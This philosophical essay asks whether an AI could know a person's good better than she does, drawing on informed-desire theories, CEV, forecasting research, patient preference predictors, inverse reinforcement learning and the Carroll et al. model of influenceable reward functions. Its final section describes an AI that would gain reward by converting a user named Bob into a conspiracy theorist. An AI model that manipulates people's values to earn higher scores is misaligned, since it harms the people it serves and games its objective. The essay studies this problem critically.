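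Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, develops a view of this kind by distinguishing ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He rejects the first as untenable and defends the second. Informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and how much a person needs to know may depend on who she is and what she is choosing. Ana might spend a week on a ward, talk to nurses who have also cared for a parent, and find out what help her father could get. She would then know much more than she did in August and still be the same person.

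It is hard to decide how much of what Ana could know the standard should include. She could learn what a week on a ward is like, and also what five years as a nurse are like, but those five years might change what she cares about. Philosophers call such an experience transformative. A standard limited to what she can learn beforehand may omit what matters most about the choice, but one that includes what she could learn by becoming a nurse faces many of the objections to full information.

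A limit on information can also make a person's good change when nothing in her life does. Don Loeb raised this problem in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) for theories that, like Brandt's, include only the science of the person's own day. Suppose a man takes a medicine that is slowly damaging his kidneys, long before any scientist could have discovered this. Even with all the information available at the time, he would still want to take it. The theory seems to imply that taking it was good for him, although the medicine did the same damage before and after the discovery. Norlin could say that the man could have learned about the damage under better conditions, but Norlin would then have to specify which conditions count.

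### Three lives in two orders

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that there may be no single answer to what a person would want if she knew everything. Nobody can know everything, so her psychology would have to change before she could. Different changes would all give her the knowledge but might leave her with different wants. Loeb added that a person who goes over the same facts many times may become bored, bitter or indifferent from the repetition itself. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy depends on repetition, so he would have to say how much is right.

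The order in which a person learns the facts can also matter. Suppose Ana is choosing between nursing, working in a pharmacy and staying at home. The invented figures below show how much learning and how much closeness to other people each life offers. She comes to give double weight to whichever of the two is more prominent in the first life she learns about.

| Life | Learning | Closeness | Total if she starts with nursing | Total if she starts with home |
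|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 5 | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Pharmacy | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Home | 1 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

The order in which she learns the same facts changes how she ranks her options. If she learns about nursing, then the pharmacy, then home, she comes to care most about learning and ranks them in that order. If she learns about them in the reverse order, she comes to care most about closeness and ranks home first, nursing second and the pharmacy last.

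A theorist who wants one ranking needs a rule for choosing the order. Ana could start with the life she already has, but that would favour home because she is used to it, and the theory is meant to correct for that kind of adaptation. The theorist could instead ignore the order and weight learning and closeness equally, which gives nursing 8, home 7 and the pharmacy 5. But choosing equal weights also means taking a view about what matters in a life, and the theory was supposed to get that view from Ana.

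Another rule would be to try every order and choose the life that wins most often. The pharmacy, like nursing, offers more learning than closeness, so of the six orders, nursing wins the four that start with nursing or the pharmacy, and home wins the other two. If childminding, which scores 1 for learning and 4 for closeness, replaces the pharmacy, home wins four orders and nursing wins two. The third option never wins, but it determines which of the other two wins more often.

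Railton could reply that a self free of cognitive error would not be swayed by the order of the lives. That is right if the order matters only because she forgot something or was tired when she reached the last life. But Ana may have reasoned without error from both sets of weights, so Railton can't say that one of her two rankings is mistaken unless he knows how much learning and closeness should matter to her. He can still say that nursing would suit her better than the pharmacy, because she ranks it higher whichever life she starts with.

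### What follows if the objections hold

A theory that defines a person's good as whatever her fully informed self would want seems to imply that, if no such self is possible, nothing is good or bad for her. But drinking petrol would obviously be bad for Ana, so it is more reasonable to reject or revise the theory than to accept this. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can also say what is good for her without mentioning an idealized self. So even if no fully informed self is possible, there may still be a fact about which life is better for Ana.

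There might be no fact about whether nursing or staying home would be better for her, even if either would be better than destitution. In that case, an adviser who told her that nursing was better for her would be saying something untrue, whether the adviser was an aunt who had known her since birth or an AI that had read every message she ever wrote. Either could still tell her what the course involves or what care her father would need, but she would have to decide on other grounds, such as what she thinks she owes him.

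Alternatively, there might be several equally correct answers. Nursing would be better for Ana on one acceptable way of informing her, and home would be better on another. Her own good would then give her some reason to choose either, and neither choice would be a mistake. Baldness is vague in a similar way, since no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but some people are still clearly bald.

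Fumagalli describes a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that fits this possibility. They count one option as unambiguously better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. If people's choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, it is indeterminate which option is better for them, unless a demonstrable mistake explains the variation. Applied to Ana's rankings, the method puts nursing above the pharmacy but leaves the order of nursing and home undecided. Fumagalli argues that such partial answers can still be useful. For example, if people's willingness to pay for something varies with how the question is worded, an economist may still be able to set upper and lower bounds on it.

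An adviser in this position should give Ana both rankings and explain that they differ over how much closeness matters. More data about her would not produce a single ranking. If an assistant first shows her the messages about studying and then reports that she prefers nursing, it may have determined the answer by choosing the order. Nursing wins in four of the six orders in the example, but that does not make it 67 per cent likely to be better for her.

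The remaining possibility is that one life is better for Ana, but it is hard to find out which. A hedonist would say this if one life would contain more pleasure overall, however difficult that is to forecast. On this view, Sobel and Rosati have found faults in one method of learning what is good for a person, and a better method might avoid them. It would make sense to estimate the odds that a given life is better for Ana, and more evidence could improve the estimate. A human or AI adviser could also be right about this when Ana was wrong.

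An adviser could get some evidence about which possibility is true by informing people in several ways and seeing whether their answers converge as they learn more. Convergence would suggest that there is an answer to find, although the methods might all share a bias. If careful people's answers still depended on how they were informed, and nobody could identify a mistake, it would be more likely that several answers are correct. The same result could also mean that there is no fact of the matter, or that the evidence is still too poor.

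### The forum discussion of coherent extrapolated volition

The LessWrong post co-written by the user crazy88 argues that CEV can still work despite problems that would refute Railton's theory. Railton was explaining what a person's good is, so his theory has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method for an AI to find out what people value, and it can be useful even if it sometimes gives wrong answers.

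The post describes a version based on a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of Ana, starting from different points in her life and developing in different directions. Some of them would form a parliament, where they would vote and trade votes. No version would have to live more than one life, so the problems with memory and amnesia would not arise. Voting would combine the advice of Ana's many selves.

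Sobel also objected that the idealized self, after experiencing much richer lives, might think the actual person is so limited that she would be better off dead. People might think the same about their own lives after severe brain damage, because they compare the new life with the old one. The judgement would reflect the size of the difference between the two lives and could be wrong about how good the remaining life is. The post concedes that this objection may still apply.

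Yudkowsky attributed this to the known human tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, typically 2 to 2.5 times as strongly. Researchers can exploit this asymmetry to make people's preferences circular, so an AI would have to remove it anyway to get a consistent set of wants. If the AI also gave the idealized self an accurate model of Ana, that self would know how much Ana enjoys her life and how large an improvement would seem to her. Another commenter thought such a superior self would obviously advise raising Ana to its own level.

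No member of the parliament would have lived every life, so on Sobel's view none could compare them all properly. The post also warns that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". If the simulations were detailed enough, they might be people to whom the AI's makers had moral responsibilities. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle disagreements within one person when philosophers do not accept it as a final way of weighing different people's well-being.

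Yudkowsky replied to Sobel's worry about conflicting selves that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the available hardware can model. But modelling more voices does not settle how many seats each kind of life should have in a parliament of those voices. A parliament mostly of Anas who became nurses might well vote differently from one mostly of Anas who stayed at home. If one life is better for Ana, a bad allocation of seats is an error that the AI's makers could try to correct. If there are several correct answers, the makers would be choosing between them when they allocated the seats.

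## The case that an AI could know a person's good better than they do

If one of Ana's possible lives is better for her than the others, an adviser can be right or wrong about which one it is, and Ana may not be the best judge. She has some advantages, since she feels her own moods and remembers things she never wrote down. But people make systematic mistakes about how they will feel and what they will do, and others can sometimes predict these things better. An AI could draw on more evidence about Ana than any friend has, and on how similar choices turned out for thousands of other people. If her good depends on how her life feels, as hedonists hold, or on what she would want if she knew more, as informed-desire theorists hold, then whoever can best predict that has the best evidence about her good.

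How strongly a study supports this argument depends on what the researchers counted as the right answer. If the right answer is whatever a person says, a predictor can at best match her. It can do better than her only if the study tests something she could also get wrong, such as how she will feel next year.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. In a 1998 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. They expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years, but academics who had been refused tenure reported being about as happy as those who had got it. Gilbert's explanation is that people overlook how good they are at coming to terms with bad news.

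Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that researchers had produced much of this exaggeration by asking two different questions. They asked people beforehand how they would feel about an event, but afterwards asked how they felt in general, when the event might not be on their minds. In Levine's experiments, people asked about the event both times were fairly accurate. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that studies without this flaw had also found the exaggeration. In a reanalysis of earlier studies, also from 2012, the psychologists Mathieu and Gosling found that people with more positive forecasts tended to have more positive feelings afterwards, though the average correlation was only about 0.28 (1 would be perfect). Exaggeration alone need not lead to bad choices, because if Ana overestimates the misery of both lives equally, she can still pick the better one.

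Other people's experience can be a better guide than imagination. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, 25 students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. Compared with how much the students said they enjoyed the date, predictions based on the other woman's reaction were off by about half as much. But the students believed that the profile would be more useful. Ana could similarly learn from carers who went to nursing school. She could talk to a few of them, while a company with millions of users might learn from thousands.

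People who know someone well can also see what that person overlooks. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross found in 1999 that students were more confident than their parents and roommates about how long their romantic relationships would last, but less accurate. Whether the couple stayed together determined who was right, so the students could be wrong.

### Speaking for patients who cannot speak

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on a review of 16 studies that gave hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. One scenario asked whether doctors should try to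 revive the patient if her heart stopped during a long coma. Overall, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median accuracy of 71 per cent, although one study it covers found that surrogates were more accurate after such discussions.

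These studies counted the patient's own reply to the scenario as the correct answer, so they can show that one predictor is better than another, but not that anyone knows better than the patient.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted what patients would choose after a stroke, and they agreed with the patients 76.5 per cent of the time overall. For one drug treatment, agreement was 96 per cent because nearly everyone wanted the drug, but the surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

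Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases, which were probably easier than those in the full review. Knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage over a rule that made the same prediction for everyone with the same prognosis.

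Annette Rid and David Wendler then proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to find out how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction like this would not respect the patient as an individual, because it would not be based on her own values or reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), including Rid and Wendler, defend their answer to this objection, a personalized predictor. They would train a language model further on material by or about the patient, such as interviews, questionnaires, health records and emails.

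### The first prototype

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two critics of the personalized predictor, have since helped to build something like it with other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (NEJM AI, 2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. Three models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and the researchers checked the predictions against participants' own survey answers. One model used only demographic facts, another added information likely to be in medical records, and the third added personal preferences and values. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. The best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners.

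The partners were right only about 58 per cent of the time, and many answered that they did not know, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast episode about the study. They may not have realised how little they knew. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed 667 people from the same Swiss survey, and more than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

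Always guessing "yes" is a harder standard to beat. In the sample that Meier and colleagues studied, 63.3 per cent wanted resuscitation, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. The samples are not identical, but using all its information about each person seems to have made the best model only about seven percentage points more accurate than that. The hosts of Code & Cure also report that demographic facts such as age and sex were stronger predictors than people's values. The prototype therefore supports the claim that an algorithm can predict a woman's answer better than her husband can, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm's predictions reflect much about her in particular.

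Many of the participants' answers were also based on a mistake. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that only 9.3 per cent of Swiss respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, even with resuscitation. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely not to want resuscitation. A model that reproduces people's answers reproduces the effects of this ignorance. But an AI could also use the answers of well-informed people to estimate what a patient would say if she knew the odds, which is what an informed-desire theorist wants to know. The estimate could still be wrong, because people who know the odds may differ from her in other ways.

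### Objections to the personalized predictor

Starke and Jox worry that a language model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data, even after further training on a particular patient's data. This would most harm people with unusual wishes, like the stroke patients who would have refused the drug. Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own data influence the model and run experiments to see whether the adjustment works. They give a similar reply to the complaint that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's answer, and add that wording affects people's answers too.

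Starke and Jox also object that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma helps, even if nobody knows why. A model could also offer evidence for relatives to check. In their example, it finds an old email, written after a friend's father had a stroke, in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Ana's assistant could similarly show her the message about her brother.

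The evidence may misrepresent the person. Critics point out that people curate how they appear on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people planning their care with doctors and relatives may also give the answers they think others want, and that each person should decide in advance which data a predictor may use. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Ana's wishes probably depend on all three, since she wrote her message in the evening, in the month she backed away, about a father who needs her.

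Other critics note that patients are often wrong about what they will want later. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor only has to improve on current practice, which relies on surrogates and on instructions patients wrote in advance. But the criticism also applies to how researchers test predictors. If patients are often wrong about what they would want in a coma, a predictor that reproduces their answers reproduces their mistakes, and researchers usually have nothing better to test it against. As Earp and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who dies cannot confirm the decision, and one who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness.

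Developers also have to decide what to predict. In a BMJ blog post, the team planning a resuscitation assistant considered predicting the decision in the patient's records, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would probably have reached together. The philosopher Schwan asked whether the personalized predictor should predict what the patient would choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose what best fits her values. They do not want the predictor to recommend refusing a drip if the patient would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles.

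This makes the proposal more relevant to Ana, whose fear of the entrance test may be like the fear of needles. It also makes the predictor harder to test, because a survey records what people answer but not which answer best fits their values. It would help a little if, as one suggestion the review welcomes, the predictor drafted a person's instructions while she was still well and could correct them. Ana is well too, so her assistant can ask her whether it has understood her.

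### Simulating a person from an interview

Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind tested language models on a much wider range of questions. According to Earp and colleagues, an AI interviewed each of 1,052 people for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each interview to simulate that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long American questionnaire about social attitudes. The researchers judged the simulated answers against the participants' own.

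The researchers reported a score of 85 per cent, which is the simulations' rate of agreement with the participants divided by the participants' rate of agreement with themselves when they repeated the survey two weeks later. In the original paper, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), the simulations matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers, and the participants matched about 81 per cent of their own. Earp and colleagues suggest that a medical predictor with something like 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the surrogates' 68 per cent has not been adjusted in this way, so it should be compared with the simulations' 69 per cent, and the surrogates and simulations were answering different questions.

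It makes sense to account for people's inconsistency, since nobody can reliably predict answers that change from one fortnight to the next. But a predictor could in principle match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose Ana would say on 80 evenings out of 100 that she wants to study. Her answers on two evenings chosen at random would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while someone who always predicted that she wants to study would be right 80 per cent of the time. If she sent her August message on one of the other 20 evenings, an assistant with years of her messages could be a better guide to her usual view than she was that night.

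Language models do not always learn much from examples of a person's decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether they could predict which patient a person would choose to receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of that person's earlier decisions improved their predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was about 82 per cent accurate, or 76 per cent when people could also remain undecided, so the examples contained enough information to predict individuals fairly well.

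### Past choices and written instructions

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared what people say about their preferences with what their choices reveal. The 267 participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, some easy and others with no obvious best option. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, which the researchers treated as the right answers. The researchers did not tell them this at the time, so they had no reason to follow their own instructions. Both the instructions and the choices could affect how much money they received.

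| What the AI agent had to go on | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

This experiment supports the argument more directly than the medical studies do, because it could show that people's descriptions of themselves were wrong. On average, participants' past choices were a better guide than their instructions, and as few as two choices could match the instructions if the choices were not easy. Instructions that an AI wrote from the choices also did better than the participants' own, so their main difficulty seems to have been putting their preferences into words. But the advantage was only three percentage points, and for 28 per cent of participants their own instructions worked better.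 A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices reached 75 per cent, so the AI had no special insight into the participants.

Participants whose choices broke the usual rules of consistency were harder to predict, especially from their own instructions. Someone breaks these rules if, for example, they prefer a sure sum to a gamble on a larger one, but switch when the chances of winning both fall by the same proportion. Each such violation lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by about four percentage points, and of predictions from choices by two to three. One possible reason is that these participants' preferences are more complicated and so harder to describe.

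People also often misjudged which kind of evidence represented them better. Each participant could hand decisions to either the agent that had their choices or the agent that had their instructions. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56 per cent picked it, which is not clearly better than chance.

When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Given identical records of Ana's life, one assistant might therefore go by her message and another by her months of work on the application.

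Choosing between lotteries is much simpler than choosing a career, and the right answer was known within the hour. Ellis and Huang note that when people's words and choices differ because of temptation or a wish to look good, what they truly prefer may be unclear.

### Inferring why people do things

To help Ana, an adviser would need to know why she is withdrawing as well as what she will probably do. The system in *Behavior Latticing* looks for such motives in records of people's computer use. It describes what a person did, looks for patterns and tensions within each day, and then combines these across days. One participant checked Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and his peers' salaries. The system connected these behaviors and inferred that he judges himself by external measures. He knew he did each of these things but had not connected them.

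Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated the inferred motivations as less accurate than the more factual statements of an earlier system (an average of 1.30 against 1.72), but as much more revealing of who they were (1.17 against −0.37). In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. They thought proposals based on inferred motivations addressed their underlying needs better than proposals based only on the task (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), and found the two equally useful in the short term.

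The person's own opinion again determined whether the inference was right, but here she gave it after seeing the inference. This allows a system to find out something about a person before she knows it herself, provided she recognises it when she sees it. One participant said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion. Recognition is imperfect evidence, though, because people also see themselves in horoscopes. A stricter test would mix in statements about other participants and ask each person to pick out the ones about herself.

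The system also made mistakes that more data might correct. It observed one woman only during her spring break, and she said its conclusions fitted who she was that week but not how she sees herself in general. Another participant objected that the system had treated the time he spent cooking with friends as a problem because it took time from his research. He agreed that the two were in tension, but not that this was bad for him, and a longer record of how he spent his time would not have shown whether he or the system was right.

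## The case that predicting people's choices does not reveal their good

Some researchers think more data could never settle a dispute like the one over the man who cooked with his friends. In their view, an AI could predict everything Ana does and still not know what is good for her.

### One choice, many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out what people value from what they do. It needs an assumption about how well people pursue their values. If a chess player loses her queen, an observer who assumes she plays perfectly has to conclude that she wanted to lose it.

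Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much she values it, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person values.

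A simple model shows what this means for Ana. Suppose the chance that she applies to nursing school is

P(apply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − c)))

Here u is how much better studying would be than staying at home, by Ana's own values, and c is a penalty from nine years of adaptation that makes her less likely to study but doesn't reflect her values. The chance that she chooses to study is one half when u equals c and rises towards 1 as u grows.

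The chance is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12, both when u is 2 and c is 4 and when u is −2 and c is 0. In the first case nursing school would suit Ana and adaptation is stopping her, while in the second she is right to stay at home. Her behaviour depends only on u − c, so watching her face this choice a thousand times would show an assistant that the difference is about −2, but not what u is. The assistant could predict her choices as well as anyone could and still be unable to tell which life would be better for her.

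This problem is harder to solve than the one Ng and Russell called degeneracy. If Ana always chose what was best by her own values, an observer could narrow those values down by watching her in enough different situations. When her biases are unknown, watching her in more situations may not help. Acting on a guess about her values is also risky, because for any policy an AI might follow, some reward function is consistent with everything an observer could see Ana do and makes the resulting loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

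When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some of the simplest explanations of human behaviour are absurd. One is that a person values nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart, about as simple, in which she has the opposite values and acts against them.

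Sensible explanations take longer to write down, because they must include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they'll pay for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations. This part of the argument is less secure than the proof, because it depends on the choice of programming language and on an informal argument that human biases are complicated.

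One objection is that people judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions about what others value and the mistakes they make. They call these normative assumptions and conclude that an AI would need some too. For example, an assistant might assume that Ana's values resemble those of similar people who never had to give up studying. If most of those people were keen to study, u would be more likely to be 2.

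The assistant might also assume that adaptation fades when an option stays open. It could then check whether Ana becomes keener to apply after her brother takes over the weekday care for six months, but this test works only if the time off reduces the penalty and leaves her values alone. If the time off halves the penalty from 4 to 2, her chance of applying rises from 0.12 to 0.5. If she never had a penalty, it stays at 0.12. But a sceptic could explain the same rise without any penalty, by saying that the six months changed her values and raised u from −2 to 0.

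A language model has presumably learned many of these assumptions from human writing, so it is unlikely to conclude that Ana values nothing. The assumptions help less where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. People also disagree about whether nine years of caring have biased Ana or become part of what she values. A model could learn both views from human writing, but Ana's behaviour would not show which was right.

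### Choices that change the chooser

Ana could also ask an AI what being a nurse would be like for her. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are impossible to evaluate in advance, and Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that AI does not change this.

Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. Part of the value of being a parent is what it is like to be one, and Paul thinks that people can find this out only by having a child. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Someone who cannot put a value on parenthood cannot do this calculation, so she cannot use the theory to decide whether to have a child. Parenthood may also change what she values, as when someone who loved parties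 comes to prefer evenings at home. The theory has no rule for weighing her later values against her present ones.

Nursing would be only partly new to Ana. She has washed, fed and medicated a sick man for nine years, but she has never looked after strangers or worked nights on a ward.

Several philosophers reply to Paul that people can ask those who have already had the experience. An AI could do this on a large scale, but Villiger doubts that the necessary data exist. The numbers in the standard theory have no natural zero or unit. Being told that nursing was worth 20 to somebody else is like being told that the temperature is 20 without knowing whether the scale is Celsius or Fahrenheit. Temperature scales can be converted using the freezing and boiling points of water, but no two outcomes seem to do the same for two people's values. Ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier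 to collect, but people may use the words differently, and the value of a life depends on more than how much the person likes it. Other people's choices do not help either, because they also chose without knowing what they were choosing.

Villiger argues that even years of Ana's messages would only let an assistant place her in a narrower group of similar people. Unless people who watch a lot of baby videos tend to enjoy being parents, the fact that a woman watches them doesn't suggest that she would. The prediction can be based on how other people valued being parents or on how this woman values other things, but neither shows how she herself would value being a parent.

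This objection seems to require too much of a prediction. A doctor who expects a drug to help a patient also relies on how it affected similar people, but can still know something about this patient. Villiger allows that ordinary choices can rest on approximate values, and that a recommendation service can give someone a better idea of how much she will enjoy a film she has not seen. Ana's career matters far more than a film and is much harder to predict, but the difference seems to be one of degree. In the speed-dating experiment, another woman's report was a better guide than the students' own imagination. Reports from former carers who became nurses are therefore evidence about how nursing would feel to Ana, even though reading them is nothing like being a nurse.

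Former carers' reports are weaker evidence about whether nursing would be better for Ana than staying at home. Nurses who hated the work may have left and be hard to find, and those who stayed in the job may have come to value what it offers. Suppose that 80 out of 100 former carers who became nurses are glad they did, and that 80 out of 100 who stayed at home are glad about that. Every report could be accurate and still give Ana no reason to choose one life over the other. If only 30 of those who stayed at home were glad, the reports would be evidence for nursing, because most people in both groups would think nursing the better choice.

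Villiger's argument about changing values is harder to answer. Even if an AI could predict exactly how nursing would change Ana, somebody would still have to decide whether her present or future values should count for more, and no data can settle that. Hedonists avoid the question because they can add up the pleasure in each life whatever Ana values at the time, but desire theorists have to answer it unless their theory already tells them how to weigh desires that change over time.

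Some researchers have suggested building digital twins, which are models trained on someone's personal data. Ana's twin could simulate her after some years as a nurse, and she could talk to it. Villiger doubts that this would help her more than talking to a real nurse who used to be like her, because the twin would only be imitating someone who has had the experience.

Ana's two lives might also be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls on a par. Neither is better, but they are too different to count as equal, so tossing a coin would seem wrong. Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason for one option by committing to it. Villiger points out that someone who commits to playing tennis will go on choosing tennis, just like someone who preferred it all along. An AI that correctly predicted Ana would stay at home might therefore conclude that home had always suited her better, when her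 commitment had made it the better choice.

### Which Ana to listen to

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers an AI adviser that helps people live better by their own standards. It would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and would try to bring her closer to the second through its advice. Lang calls the main difficulty the Anchoring Problem. When people's hopes change, the adviser has to decide whether to hold on to the old ones or follow the new ones.

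Suppose the adviser reminds a lapsed vegetarian that she wanted to stop eating meat, and she replies that this does not describe her. The adviser may have misunderstood her, or she may have changed her mind. She may also still believe she should stop eating meat and be making excuses because it is hard. The adviser would ignore real changes of mind if it always held her to her old aims, but if it accepted every revision, it would help her abandon her aims whenever they became difficult.

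Lang suggests that a user who says she *never* held a value is probably correcting the model, while one who says she *no longer* holds it is probably reporting a change. Ana's message shows why this test is not enough on its own. She says she was "never the studying type", but she spent months applying and described those weeks as her best in a long time.

Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser contributes its records and the user her knowledge of her own life, and each can ask the other for reasons. A sudden, large and unexplained change calls for more explanation than a small one. The adviser can question a change but cannot veto it. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models unchanged until it learns more. Ana's assistant might ask what she was thinking when she decided to withdraw, and whether she had felt that way before and carried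 on. Saying that she would miss the afternoons with her father would explain a change of mind, but repeating that she was never the studying type would not, given how she felt in the spring.

Lang thinks the adviser should by default support the values a person has endorsed after thinking about them. But he also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that helping him is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his considered principles would have told him to turn Jim in.

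Reasoning together would probably improve the assistant's guesses, because a person can give explanations in conversation that a record of choices leaves out. But the assistant first has to decide which changes need explaining. If it starts from Ana's hopes in the spring, she has to justify withdrawing, whereas if it starts from the nine years before, the application is the sudden change and withdrawing looks like a return to normal. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself may be a sign of weakness of will, but Ana might feel guilty whichever life she chose. The assistant would also accept changes more readily from people who argue well. Lang leaves to later work the design of advisers for people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussions.

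Lang's adviser would tell Ana what it thinks she would say to herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, without claiming to know what is good for her. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of volition and has the same problem with a wife who wishes she were more obedient, because it would tell her what a more obedient version of herself would say. Lang also worries that users may trust an adviser too readily. If it told Ana she was a scholar at heart, she might believe it and start living like one, and the description would become true because she had heard it.

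### An AI that changes what it measures

A recommendation service can also make its own predictions come true. If it wrongly predicts that a viewer will like thrillers, it can learn more about her tastes, or it can keep recommending thrillers until she comes to like them, as people often do with what is familiar. Villiger, who takes this point from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, notes that the predictions become more accurate either way. High accuracy therefore does not show whether the service discovered a preference or created it.

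Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the AI's actions can change a person's reward function, so the person may score the same action differently at different times. The usual models give each person a single, fixed reward function.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. After three, his total is +100. An AI trained to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible versions of a person. If the changed version can be made happier on average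 than the original, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

They compared eight ways of deciding whose scores the AI should maximise, and found a problem with each.

| Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI may turn her into someone who is easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so the AI may change her in any way that leaves her satisfied |
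| The person's at the start | She cannot change her mind, and may be miserable pursuing aims she has outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help her values improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
| The person's at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how her values develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, is still worthwhile |
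| Those of one version chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing its aims may turn her into someone else |
| Every version's, with none worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

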